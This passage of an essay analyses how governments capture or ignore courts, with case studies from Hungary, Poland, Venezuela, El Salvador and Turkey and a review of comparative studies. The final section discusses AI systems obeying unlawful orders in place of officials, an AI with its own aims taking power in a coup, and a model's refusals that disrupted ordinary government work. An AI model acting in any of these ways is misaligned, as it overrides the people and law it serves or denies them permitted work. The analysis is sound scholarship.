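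### Taking cases away from a court

Hungary followed this sequence. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote but more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution alone. That autumn the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance payments. Fidesz responded by amending the constitution so that the court could no longer review most tax and budget laws.

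The judges declined to strike down the amendment but found that they could still review such laws on a few grounds, including human dignity. In 2011 they used that ground to annul part of the tax again. Fidesz also ended a rule that had let any citizen challenge a law, even one that did not affect them, so fewer cases reached the court.

Meanwhile, Fidesz was changing the court's membership. Previously, each party in parliament had an equal say in nominating constitutional judges. Fidesz gave itself a majority on the nominating committee and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Landau and Dixon judge that Fidesz had firm control of the court by about 2013.

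### Adding judges and retiring others

In 2004, two years after a failed coup against Venezuela's President Hugo Chávez, his allies in the legislature increased the number of Supreme Court justices from 20 to 32. A majority was now 17, so with 12 loyal new justices the government needed only five supporters among the existing ones. The same law made justices easier to dismiss, and the government used it to force out the court's vice-president. Landau and Dixon cite a study that found no Supreme Court ruling against the national government between 2005 and 2014.

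Early retirement creates vacancies without adding seats. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. Hungary's Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both ruled against the change that year. Orbán's government still kept much of what it had gained, because it had already filled many of the posts, and judges who had led courts could return to those leadership positions only if they were still vacant.

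### Disputed appointments in Poland and El Salvador

The lower house of Poland's parliament elects the 15 judges of the Constitutional Tribunal for nine-year terms. Three terms were due to end on 6 November 2015 and two more in December. On 8 October, shortly before an election it was likely to lose, the governing majority elected successors for all five seats.

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won Poland's 2015 parliamentary election. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of the five judges the previous parliament had elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the new parliament elected five of its own. The Tribunal ruled that the previous parliament had validly filled the three seats that fell vacant in November but not the two that fell vacant in December. Duda still did not swear in the three validly elected judges. The government withheld several of the Tribunal's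 later rulings from official publication, and parliament raised the majority the judges needed to strike down a law.

When the Tribunal president's term ended in December 2016, a PiS-backed successor took over and let the disputed PiS judges hear cases. The government also made some of the other judges take leave and challenged their right to sit. The previous majority had overreached by filling the December seats, but that does not justify refusing to seat the three judges whose appointments the Tribunal had upheld.

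President Nayib Bukele's party in El Salvador won a large majority in the legislature in 2021. At its first session, on 1 May, the new legislature dismissed all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber rather than waiting for vacancies. The chamber had blocked some of Bukele's pandemic detentions the year before. The constitution allowed the legislature to remove judges by a two-thirds vote for reasons set out in law, but the legislature gave these judges no hearing. It elected replacements that night, and police escorted the new judges into the court.

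Four months later the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for immediate re-election, although the chamber had held in 2014 that a president must wait ten years. Bukele won again in 2024, and the following year the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

### Discipline and case assignment in Turkey

A government can control judges by deciding where they work and which cases they hear. In Turkey, a judicial council transfers, promotes and disciplines judges. In December 2013 prosecutors began investigating corruption among allies of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister. He blamed the investigation on followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States. Gülen's followers had gained many posts in the police and courts. In 2014 parliament passed a law giving the justice minister more power over the council, but the Constitutional Court struck down parts of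 it.

The same year, Turkey created a small group of judges with authority over arrests, searches and detention before trial. For years, suspects could appeal a decision by one of these judges only to another judge in the group. The council could therefore influence who went to jail across the country by choosing relatively few judges.

In April 2015, two Istanbul judges outside this group ordered the release of a media executive and dozens of police officers. The council suspended the judges, and within days they were in jail. After a coup attempt in July 2016, the council suspended more than 2,700 judges in a single day. It eventually dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors. Some may have had links to the plotters, but the speed of the suspensions makes it hard to believe that anyone had examined each case.

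A 2017 constitutional amendment let the president choose four of the council's 13 members and parliament choose seven. The justice minister and a deputy hold the other two seats. A president whose party controls parliament can thus influence every appointment to the body that decides judges' careers.

### Budgets and intimidation

Landau and Dixon list budget cuts as another way to weaken a court, because they delay judgments and make judicial office less attractive. Opponents of a captured court can also use budget cuts. After PiS lost power in Poland in December 2023, the new majority removed the money for the Constitutional Tribunal judges' salaries from the 2025 budget, arguing that the Tribunal was no longer a legitimate court. A budget cut alone is therefore weak evidence of who is undermining the courts.

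A government can intimidate many judges by punishing one. In December 2009, María Lourdes Afiuni, a judge in Caracas, released a banker on bail because he had been detained without trial for nearly three years, longer than Venezuelan law allowed. Intelligence agents arrested her the same day, and President Hugo Chávez went on television to demand a 30-year sentence. She spent more than a year in prison and was then put under house arrest. In 2019, a court sentenced her to five years for corruption, although prosecutors had found no evidence that she had taken money. Her case showed other judges what they risked if they released someone the president wanted in jail.

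### Abusive judicial review

A captured court can stop ruling against the government. Landau and Dixon are more concerned with courts that help the government weaken democracy. They call a decision abusive if it significantly damages the "democratic minimum core" and the judges intended that damage. The core consists of free and fair elections, the political rights they depend on, and some independent checks on the government. A partisan or illiberal ruling counts as abusive only if it makes elections systematically unfair.

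In the weak form of abusive judicial review, judges uphold a harmful step that politicians have taken. In the strong form, the judges take the step themselves, often because the government lacks the votes to do it. Landau and Dixon give these examples, among others:

| Court and year | What the judges did | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, 2014 | Let the government abolish presidential term limits without a referendum | Weak |
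| Rwanda, 2015 | Refused to block an amendment that could keep President Paul Kagame in office until 2034 | Weak |
| Poland, 2017 | Upheld a law that in effect gave pro-government rallies priority over others | Weak |
| Poland, 2017 | Struck down the law on the national judicial council, so PiS could pass one that put politicians in charge of choosing its members | Strong |
| Cambodia, 2017 | Dissolved the main opposition party; the ruling party won all 125 seats at the next election | Strong |
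| Bolivia, 2017 | Set aside term limits as a violation of human rights, the year after voters had refused to extend them | Strong |

Venezuela's Supreme Court moved from the weak form to the strong one. It upheld Chávez's measures for years, including the decision to take an opposition television station off the air. In December 2015, the opposition won about two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. Before the new members took their seats, the outgoing legislature appointed 12 new justices, which kept the court under the government's control.

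The two-thirds majority mattered because it would have let the opposition amend the constitution. The Supreme Court upheld challenges to three of the election results. When the assembly seated the disputed members anyway, the justices held it in contempt and treated all its new laws as void. They then let President Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, adopt a budget without the assembly, reasoning that someone had to act in its place while it could not legislate. In March 2017 the justices claimed the assembly's remaining powers for themselves or any body they chose.

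Venezuela's justices often borrowed respectable legal ideas. Latin American human rights law limits amnesties so that military governments cannot pardon their own torturers. The justices used those limits to strike down an amnesty for the government's political opponents, four days after receiving the case.

In 2003 Costa Rica's Supreme Court removed a lifetime ban on presidential re-election, using reasoning that Landau and Dixon also find weak. They do not consider this decision abusive, because an older rule still made presidents leave office before running again and the government was not attacking other institutions.

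### Can anyone prove what the judges intended?

Landau and Dixon developed the argument in a 2021 book, *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, and several scholars responded. Mark Tushnet, in *Review of Dixon and Landau's Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, agrees that intent is the right test, because almost any constitutional change can strengthen democracy in one country and weaken it in another. But he doubts that an observer can identify that intent by examining the change itself.

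Suppose a party wins a large majority by promising to redistribute land. Judges chosen by the previous government strike down its first law, and the next election is three years away. The party might enlarge the court to stay in power forever or to keep its promise before voters lose patience, and the bill would look the same either way. Tushnet adds that judges should be politically accountable to some extent, which is why most countries give politicians a role in choosing them.

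Tushnet also questions Landau and Dixon's evidence. They rely on specialists in each country's law, many of whom openly oppose the government they describe, and they rarely present the government's legal arguments. In the Polish dispute, PiS could have argued that the two improper December appointments tainted all five. Tushnet does not know whether Polish law supports this, but he wants to see the argument before calling the party's position implausible. He thinks the Polish law about rallies probably did violate free speech, but less obviously than Landau and Dixon suggest.

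His point about sources is fair, but the taint argument does little to support PiS's position. The Tribunal had ruled on which of the five appointments were valid. The government could have said it disagreed and still obeyed, but it waited until its own judges controlled the outcome.

Tushnet proposes judging a government's purpose by what else it does. A president who takes over the courts through a lawful amendment and also jails his opponents reveals his purpose, but the takeover alone may not reveal it. His approach is closer to Landau and Dixon's than the criticism suggests, since they also looked beyond the Costa Rican ruling to the rest of the country's politics. Tushnet warns, though, that critics can mistake their dislike of a government's policies for evidence of bad intent.

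Bukele is a difficult test because his security policies are very popular. The re-election ruling is better evidence of his purpose than the dismissals of the old judges. He could explain the dismissals by saying that voters had chosen him to defeat the gangs and the judges stood in his way, but his security programme did not require a new interpretation of his own term limit.

In *Assessing "Abusive Constitutionalism" in a Complex Political Universe*, Sanford Levinson is more sceptical that outsiders can agree on such judgments. He expects most readers to accept most of Dixon and Landau's examples, but thinks people will disagree in good faith about who the villains are in some countries. From a British perspective, for example, the founders whom Americans revere were demagogues leading an illegal secession. Levinson also asks whether a court that strikes down a constitutional amendment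 in the name of the people is abusing the constitution or defending it. Colombia's court did this in 2010 to stop a president from seeking a third term, and Nicaragua's did it in 2009 to let a president stay in office.

Israel is an example of the disagreement Levinson describes. Dixon and Landau treated proposals to weaken Israel's Supreme Court as potentially abusive, partly because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition had tried to combine them with immunity from his criminal charges. Tamir (2021) objects to this in *Can Abusive Borrowing Itself Be Abusive?*, noting that the coalition had not changed the election rules and that Israelis had argued for years, often sincerely, that the court was too powerful. Tamir wrote after Netanyahu had lost office, but Netanyahu returned in December 2022 and soon began a larger effort to limit the court. This makes Dixon and Landau's worry look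 more reasonable in hindsight, but it does not settle Netanyahu's motive.

The idea of abusive judicial review withstands these objections better when it is applied to a long series of rulings than to a single one. In Venezuela, the court used several unrelated doctrines to take power away from the legislature, and the same side benefited each time, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. A single ruling such as Rwanda's, in which judges refused to find unwritten limits on the power to amend the constitution, could have come from a sincere court.

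The definition also works badly for judges acting under duress. Landau and Dixon include courts that a government has coerced, but a Burundian judge who voted for the president after a death threat may only have intended to stay alive. In such cases, the people making the threats are the ones with antidemocratic intent. Landau and Dixon accept that observers can measure the damage without deciding what the judge wanted. But observers need to know more about the judge's situation before recommending personal sanctions.

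### Poland's Pegasus inquiry

Two disputes over digital surveillance show what courts under political control or pressure have done with technical evidence and state secrets. Neither involved AI.

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Polish security services acquired it in 2017, under the PiS government, and the prosecutor general reported in 2024 that they had used it against 578 people. One was Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019.

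In January 2024, after PiS had lost power, parliament passed a resolution setting up a committee to investigate. PiS legislators challenged the resolution, and on 10 September 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal held that it was unconstitutional because of the way parliament had set up the inquiry. By then PiS majorities had elected all the Tribunal's judges, two of whom were former PiS legislators.

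The committee ignored the ruling, arguing that the Tribunal was improperly composed. But witnesses could still cite it as a reason not to testify. Zbigniew Ziobro, whose justice ministry had helped pay for Pegasus, did so, and he appeared only when police brought him in a year later.

The Tribunal was reviewing a parliamentary resolution, not the surveillance itself, so the case does not show how it would have treated a victim's complaint. The ruling probably also falls outside Landau and Dixon's definition, because stopping one inquiry does not make elections unfair. But it does show that a captured court can remain useful to a party that has lost office. Argentina's judges had abandoned falling governments partly because the next government could remove them, whereas Poland's judges had fixed nine-year terms and so had less reason to please the new majority.

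### ByLock and mass convictions in Turkey

After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's government again blamed Gülen's followers, whom it now classed as an armed terrorist organisation. Its intelligence service had obtained data from the servers of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Officials used the data to identify about 100,000 suspected users. Turkish courts reasoned that only members of Gülen's network used the app, so they treated its use as almost conclusive proof of membership.

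The identification was sometimes wrong, and people went to jail because of it. In December 2017 prosecutors in Ankara acknowledged that other apps had redirected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the owners' knowledge.

In 2017, a court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months in prison. It relied mainly on his alleged use of ByLock, supported by his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association. He denied using the app and asked for an independent examination of the data.

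In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him. Under Turkish law, a person commits the offence only by knowingly and willingly joining an armed organisation. By 11 votes to 6, the judges held that Turkey's courts had in effect skipped that requirement by inferring guilt almost automatically from use of the app, and so had violated the rule against punishment without law. By 16 votes to 1, they found the trial unfair because Yalçınkaya had no real opportunity to test the raw data. They also found that using his lawful union membership against him violated his freedom of association.

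The European judges objected to how much the Turkish courts had inferred from ByLock data and to how little the defence could check, but they did not rule out the data as evidence. Because about 8,500 similar applications were waiting in Strasbourg, the judges told Turkey to address the problem across all such cases. A Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024 and convicted him again.

These convictions alone do not prove capture, because independent English judges made a similar mistake when they trusted Horizon's records. The events before and after the convictions are stronger evidence. Turkish judges were deciding ByLock cases soon after the authorities had dismissed thousands of their colleagues, some for allegedly using ByLock, so a judge who doubted the evidence risked looking like a sympathiser. In England, appeal judges began quashing convictions once the High Court had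 exposed Horizon's faults, and Parliament later quashed most of the rest. But the Turkish court that retried Yalçınkaya convicted him again, even after the European Court of Human Rights had explained what was wrong with the first conviction.

The comparison with AI is limited because ByLock's logs recorded connections to a server, while a model might estimate how likely someone is to belong to a group. But a defendant would need similar things to challenge either kind of evidence, such as access to the underlying data, an independent expert and a judge who could safely accept the expert's findings. Turkey's experience suggests that the data and the expert would achieve little without such a judge.

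### Why keep a court at all?

In an essay in *Democratic Decay* (Canadian Journal of Comparative and Contemporary Law, 2021), Hirschl observes that governments able to dismiss or frighten judges usually keep the institutions of constitutional democracy but empty them of substance. Such a government could presumably close the courts, but it keeps them partly because businesses and citizens still need judges for ordinary disputes. Abolishing a court is also hard to disguise and could lead foreign governments to impose sanctions.

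A captured court can also do things that the ruler legally cannot. Bolivia's President Evo Morales had lost a referendum on lifting term limits, and holding another would have been risky. The constitutional court lifted the limits without a second vote. Abolishing the court would not have achieved this, because he needed someone with the authority to interpret the constitution.

The legitimacy a captured court adds depends on its reputation. Landau and Dixon expect a court with a history of independence, such as Poland's, to be more valuable to its captors than one that nobody ever trusted. A court also adds more legitimacy if it sometimes rules against the government. Hungary's Constitutional Court mostly supported Fidesz but ruled against it in several major cases.

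Some rulers capture a court and still don't benefit. In 2012 a court appointed by Senegal's President Abdoulaye Wade let him seek a third term. Opponents called the decision a constitutional coup, and voters removed him. In 2017 Venezuela's justices claimed the legislature's powers, but withdrew that part of the ruling within days. The country's own attorney general denounced them, and the United States imposed sanctions on them.

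Tamir doubts that captured courts deceive many people. He argues that citizens can see what is happening, opponents have good reason to explain it, and foreign governments usually talk to those opponents. He may be right, but a ruling can be useful even when it deceives few people. Venezuela's justices withdrew only their most extreme claim and continued to treat the assembly's laws as void, so the opposition still could not legislate.

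A court ruling may be all the reason officials need to comply with a government. In August 2024 Venezuela's Supreme Court certified Maduro's re-election, although the electoral authority had not published detailed results and the opposition had produced tally sheets showing that he had lost heavily. Many foreign governments rejected the decision, but it gave Venezuelan officials a legal basis for treating him as president.

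El Salvador's new judges provided the same kind of legal cover and met less resistance. In 2021 they ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, although several provisions of the constitution still prohibited it. The electoral tribunal announced the next day that it would comply, and in 2023 it registered Bukele as a candidate.

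## Do independent courts stop leaders from entrenching themselves?

El Salvador's judges approved a second term for President Nayib Bukele only after his party had chosen them, so nobody can know whether their predecessors would have stopped him. Other courts have stopped leaders from staying in office. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe run for a third term. Uribe was very popular, but he obeyed the ruling and left office that year. In February 2024 Senegal's Constitutional Council annulled an election delay that would have kept President Macky Sall in power for months longer. Sall accepted the ruling, and an opposition candidate won the vote in March.

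Political scientists compare many countries over decades to find out how often independent courts stop leaders from entrenching themselves. Most of their results suggest that independent courts help, but they struggle to separate the effect of a court from the intentions of the leader it faces.

### Established courts and new ones

Gibler and Randazzo (2011), in *Testing the Effects of Independent Judiciaries on the Likelihood of Democratic Backsliding*, compared 163 countries between 1960 and 2000. They found that established independent courts prevented moves towards authoritarian rule in every type of state. Established courts also helped prevent the collapse of non-democratic governments, so they may protect stability as much as democracy. New courts were associated with more collapses in both democracies and non-democracies.

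Gibler and Randazzo conclude that the benefits of courts take time to develop. This is plausible, because a new court has no record that would lead the public to defend it. But countries often create courts after a revolution or the fall of a dictator, when any government is fragile, so the next collapse may have nothing to do with the court. Established courts may also seem more protective than they are, because courts last only where no leader destroys them, and many old courts may be in countries whose leaders never tried.

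### Courts in a declining democracy

*How democracies prevail* (Boese and colleagues, 2021) looked separately at whether a democracy avoids a serious decline and whether it survives one that has begun. It used ratings from 1900 to 2019 by Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that surveys specialists on each country. A decline counted as serious if a country's electoral democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 over the whole episode. There were 96 such episodes, 59 of which began after 1992. Democracy survived in only 19 of the 84 that had ended.

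Democracies with stronger judicial constraints on the government were more likely to avoid a decline and more likely to survive one if it happened. Constraints from the legislature had no clear association with either outcome.

The published estimates allow a rough calculation of how much courts might matter. In an average year, about 14% of the democracies already in decline broke down. If judicial constraints were 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and nothing else changed, that risk would fall to about 7%, and the chance of surviving five years would rise from 47% to about 69%. For a democracy not yet in decline, the same increase would cut the yearly risk of entering decline from about 2.2% to 1%.

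These would be large effects if courts caused them, but Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claim. Their measure of judicial constraints also combines the independence of judges with whether the government respects the constitution and obeys rulings. A president who begins to violate the constitution therefore lowers the country's judicial score even if its judges are as independent as before. Part of the result may be that leaders who break some rules go on to break others.

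### What measures of independence can miss

V-Dem asks specialists how often a country's highest court follows the government's wishes in cases that matter to the government, whatever the judges think the law requires. It also asks how often the government complies with important rulings it dislikes. Several specialists usually answer for each country, and a statistical model adjusts for some specialists rating more harshly than others. The model cannot correct an error they all share. For example, specialists who see a president becoming more authoritarian may assume that the judges have given in to the president.

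Linzer and Staton's index treats its eight indicators as imperfect measures of judicial independence, which can't be observed directly. It gives more weight to the indicators that track independence closely, and it reports a range of uncertainty around each country's score. This reduces the effect of one bad indicator, but indicators based on expert opinion can still be wrong in the same way. The index also uses a country's past scores to help estimate later ones, which may make a sudden purge look like a gradual decline.

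Both measures can overrate a court that avoids conflict. Suppose courts in two countries each receive ten cases that matter to their president. The first court rules against the president in six, and he obeys four of the rulings. The second finds procedural reasons not to hear the hardest cases and rules against the president in only two minor ones, and he obeys both. The second court has a perfect compliance record, but the first changed what the president did twice as often. Egypt's constitutional court earned its reputation for boldness partly by avoiding conflict, since it never ruled on the emergency laws.

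### Which protections on paper work

Researchers disagree about whether formal protections make judges more independent in practice. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) examines six protections that a constitution may contain: a declaration that judges are independent, life tenure, a selection process that no single actor controls, a difficult removal procedure, limited grounds for removal, and protected salaries. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges were associated with greater independence in practice, and they worked in combination.

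Secure tenure for judges and a selection process shared among several parties are each of little use without the other. A president who picks the judges alone can choose loyalists, whom secure tenure then protects. If several parties pick the judges but the president can dismiss them, he can remove any who rule against him.

The association was strongest in authoritarian countries and in countries where other institutions already checked the executive. El Salvador's experience fits the need for other checks, because requiring a two-thirds vote to remove judges protects them well when the legislature is divided but hardly at all when one party holds two-thirds of the seats.

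### Weak courts as a symptom

Leaders who intend to stay in power may weaken the courts first. Weak courts and entrenchment would then appear together even if weak courts did not cause entrenchment. Researchers call this reverse causation.

Bukele's presidency shows how this can happen. According to Freedom House's *Foundations of Freedom*, he refused to obey a ruling by El Salvador's constitutional judges and urged the security forces to ignore it. In 2021 his party forced through the judges' dismissal, even though they had ruled it unconstitutional. His government also changed an employment law, which helped it replace hundreds of other judges. A dataset would record a collapse in judicial independence in 2021 and a second consecutive term in 2024. This would make it look as though the weak court caused the second term. The new judges did help him by allowing that term, but his party later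 abolished term limits, so he might have found another way to stay.

Leaders can entrench themselves more often where courts are weak even if the courts have no effect on whether they succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 leaders plan to stay in power indefinitely, and that 60% of those 20 succeed whatever the courts do. Most of the 20 weaken the courts anyway, as a precaution. The other 80 leave when their terms end, and only a few of them inherit weak courts.

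| | Entrenched, with weak courts | Entrenched, with strong courts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who plan to stay | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| Other leaders | 0 of 8 | 0 of 72 |
| All leaders | 9 of 23 (39%) | 3 of 77 (4%) |

A researcher who could see only the bottom row would find entrenchment ten times as common where courts are weak, even though the courts in this example make no difference. Real researchers cannot observe a leader's plans, so they have to address the problem in other ways. Boese and colleagues compared each year's outcome with the strength of the courts a year earlier. That helps when a leader attacks the courts and the elections at the same time, but not much with a leader like Bukele, who replaced the judges three years before he needed them.

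Elected leaders are more likely to attack courts after other checks have weakened, for example when legislative committees stop meeting or the opposition boycotts parliament, according to a study of 98 countries over 31 years summarised in *The Global Assault on the Judiciary* (Haggard and Tiede, 2024). *Judicial Backsliding … and resurgence* (Tiede, 2024) reports that the independence of the highest court fell significantly in 36 countries between 1990 and 2021, and that 28 of them fit this pattern. So did 30 of the 49 countries that purged judges and 17 of the 27 that packed courts. Populist leaders were more likely to attack courts, but the governing party's control of the legislature made no significant difference to whether an attack began.

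Some of these declines may have been minor, since a statistically significant fall in an expert rating does not always mean a constitutional crisis. Tiede, for example, lists Portugal with Turkey and Venezuela among the countries where the decline was still under way in 2021.

The findings also change how we should read the earlier result from Boese and colleagues, who found no separate benefit from a strong legislature once they had accounted for the strength of the courts. If a legislature helps mainly by protecting judges, their comparison would hide its contribution. Tiede's evidence on recovery also suggests that courts rely on other institutions. Among 19 countries where the attack on the highest court had ended by 2021, legislative checks grew stronger in all 12 where the court recovered, but in only four of the seven where it did not.

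Studying one court closely can reveal more about cause and effect than comparing more scores. *Overruling the Executive* (Garcia-Holgado, 2025) examines how Argentina's Supreme Court resisted the expansion of presidential power between 2007 and 2015. It argues that autonomous judges can use judicial review to stop a government from taking over or replacing institutions through legislation. In 2013, for example, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government passed a law letting voters elect, from party lists, most members of the council that selects and disciplines judges. The court struck down the law's main provisions, and the government cancelled the vote.

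The judges acted before the president could control their careers, which supports the view that courts can stop entrenchment. But Fernández, who had won re-election easily in 2011, had become less popular by 2013, so Helmke's theory that Argentine judges turn against weakening governments could also explain the timing.

### Do governments obey?

The ruling had an effect only because Fernández's government obeyed it. The United States is now a test of whether old and independent courts can rely on the same obedience. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency during Trump's second term and puts American democracy back at its 1965 level.

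The federal courts publish no regular count of how often the government obeys them. The Washington Post, the chief federal judge in Minnesota and the Justice Department have each produced a partial count, using different definitions of non-compliance.

| Count | What counted as non-compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, July 2025 | An accusation that officials had defied a ruling or frustrated the court's oversight | 57 of the 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration |
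| Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, Minnesota, January 2026 | An order that, according to the court's judges, the immigration enforcement agency had violated | 96 orders in 74 cases |
| Justice Department, New Jersey, February 2026 | A violation that the department itself admitted | More than 50 violations in about 550 immigration cases |

The Washington Post's figure of about 35% includes accusations that no judge had confirmed and conduct such as giving false information or working around an order, so it does not mean that the government ignored a third of all court orders. The figure falls to 17% as a share of all 337 lawsuits the newspaper examined. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties had often agreed with the accusations, though none had yet punished anyone.

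Schiltz's list is stronger evidence of actual violations because it came from judges. But it does not give the total number of orders, so it cannot be used to calculate a violation rate. Schiltz said that busy judges compiled it in a hurry and that it almost certainly left out many violations.

The New Jersey count works out to roughly one violation for every ten or eleven cases. The violations ranged from missed deadlines to moving detainees out of the state against a judge's order, and the department called them unintentional. An overwhelmed office could commit many such violations without planning to defy the courts, but a detainee who is wrongly moved may lose contact with a lawyer even if the move was a mistake.

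The Minnesota and New Jersey figures come from immigration detention, where judges issued large numbers of short, urgent orders, so they are a poor guide to how the government treats a ruling against a major policy. In Anthropic's case, for instance, the government complied with the California injunction for more than five months. A compliance rate also counts every order equally, so a president who obeyed 99 rulings about detention hearings and ignored one about an election would have a rate of 99%.

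### From constitutional crises to disputes about AI

The large studies measure whether democracies survive, so they contain no direct evidence on whether judges can correct a faulty benefits model or stop a ministry from punishing a supplier. Dutch courts rank among the most independent in the world, but they upheld the childcare clawbacks for most of a decade. English courts were also independent when they convicted sub-postmasters in the Horizon prosecutions. In both cases the judges relied too heavily on what the authorities told them.

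Compliance is probably also harder to check in AI cases. Everyone can see whether a president leaves office after a court enforces a term limit, but very few people can tell whether an agency has switched off a model or kept using it under another name. After the SyRI judgment, reporters had to uncover that a close variant was still in use. A government's good record of obeying election rulings is therefore only weak evidence that it will obey an order about software.

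The findings on how countries select and remove judges apply more easily to AI cases, because the same judges often hear both kinds of case. A judge who could lose her job for enforcing a term limit could also lose it for stopping a surveillance programme that the president values. That pressure would be much weaker in a dispute the president does not care about. Under an arrangement like Franco's, with special tribunals for political cases, Ruth could still win her disability grant, while an opposition politician who challenged the software tracking his phone would probably lose.

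## How could AI make courts easier to capture or ignore?

Nobody has yet documented a government using AI to capture a court or escape its orders. Two arguments describe how this could happen, one about the officials who carry out court orders and the other about a ruler's reasons for tolerating judges, but both are predictions. There is direct evidence on how judges respond to advice from software and on how Chinese courts use software to supervise judges.

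### Argued: AI officials might never refuse an order

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers and commanders held back, and legislators got inside and voted down the decree within hours. A court later issued a warrant to detain Yoon. His guards blocked investigators on 3 January 2025, but most did not resist when a much larger force returned on 15 January, and the investigators arrested him.

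People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this need. A leader who could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to him would need far fewer supporters.

AI could make court orders easier to ignore by replacing officials who might refuse to ignore them. Suppose a judge orders a ministry to release a detainee, and the minister tells his staff to ignore the order. Today a lawyer, a records clerk and a prison governor all handle the file, and any of them might obey the judge, call a newspaper or resign. If software does the lawyer's and the clerk's work and follows the minister's instructions, only the governor is left to object, and the software may never show him the order.

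*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why American officials sometimes refuse illegal orders. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president could prosecute those who do break it, and many officials have their own moral limits. AI systems have none of these incentives by default, and they would not leak to the press. They could also act before a court can intervene. Judge Lin blocked the penalties against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which is quick for a court, but software could cancel thousands of permits in an afternoon.

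For AI to leave courts powerless in this way, several things would have to be true.

| Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI can do the work of most officials, including those who use force | Software can do a growing share of office work, but arresting someone still takes people |
| The ruler controls what the systems obey | Governments mostly rely on models that private companies train |
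| The systems carry out unlawful orders | This depends on their training; current models refuse some requests |
| Nobody stops the ruler from replacing the officials | Legislatures, unions and courts can object while it is happening |
| Human officials refuse often enough for their loss to matter | Mixed: some South Korean soldiers held back, while Robodebt continued despite legal warnings |

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Claude refused some government requests, and the Pentagon could not simply order it to comply. Those refusals mostly disrupted ordinary work and were not a defence of the law, but they show that a supplier can build limits into a model. Such limits are weak, though. The Pentagon responded by excluding the supplier, and a ruler could look for a more accommodating company or adapt a model that anyone can download.

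A ruler could not be certain of the systems' loyalty either. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter argued that a person using AI to seize power would have to trust it, since he could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. A system with aims of its own might then take power for itself. That risk could deter a cautious ruler, but it should not do much to reassure the court.

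The argument also tends to overrate human officials. Yoon's guards obstructed a court order before they gave way, and the immigration agency that violated 96 orders in Minnesota was run by human staff. An agency that relied on one AI system could in principle obey a judge more fully than a large workforce does, because a single change would apply the ruling to everyone. When recipients beat Robodebt at the tribunal, however, the government did not apply the rulings to everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues list AI that automatically complies with court orders as a question for research.

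AI is not close to replacing officials on this scale. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it has not yet transformed the US executive branch. Schneier on Security's *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (2025) notes that the Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development, including ones to assess disaster damage and look for fraudulent bills. These applications help officials do their jobs, and using AI to replace officials would be new.

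A government could use AI much sooner to find officials who might refuse orders. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a way to resign, and that it later asked employees what they had done that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that a government could use the same technology to search every message a civil servant sends for signs of disloyalty. Frightened officials may then obey as reliably as software would. He gives no evidence that anyone has done this, but it would not require robots or a technical breakthrough.

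### Argued: a ruler who expects to win needs less insurance

Second, under Ginsburg's insurance theory, an independent court becomes less valuable to a ruler if AI-assisted surveillance or persuasion makes her less likely to lose office. The president in the earlier example needed at least a 29% chance of losing before an independent court was worth having. If AI cut her chance of losing from 50% to 20%, she would prefer a court she controlled.

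The best evidence that AI can make a government more secure comes from China. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But fewer protests in a city do not necessarily mean a longer hold on national power, especially in a country where the ruling party faces no competitive elections.

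Evidence from competitive elections is weaker and points in both directions. Poland's security services used Pegasus spyware against the opposition's campaign chief in 2019. The governing party, PiS, won that year's election but lost power in 2023. Pegasus is not AI, but it gave the government closer access to its opponents than most AI surveillance would. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. He says China has used it to influence Taiwanese elections. In January 2024, Taiwan's voters nevertheless elected the presidential candidate Beijing opposed. The candidate might have won by more without the campaign, so the result does not show that it failed.

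Opposition parties can use persuasive AI too, so it gives an incumbent a lasting advantage only if the government has better tools, more data or control over what people see. Surveillance favours incumbents more clearly, because an opposition party cannot search tax records or street camera footage.

Even if AI made defeat less likely, it could also make it more frightening, because a president who loses office hands her surveillance system to her successor. If that doubled the value of a court's protection in the example, the threshold would fall from 29% to about 17%, and a president with a 20% chance of losing would still want independent judges, but only if she believed they could restrain a successor who had her tools.

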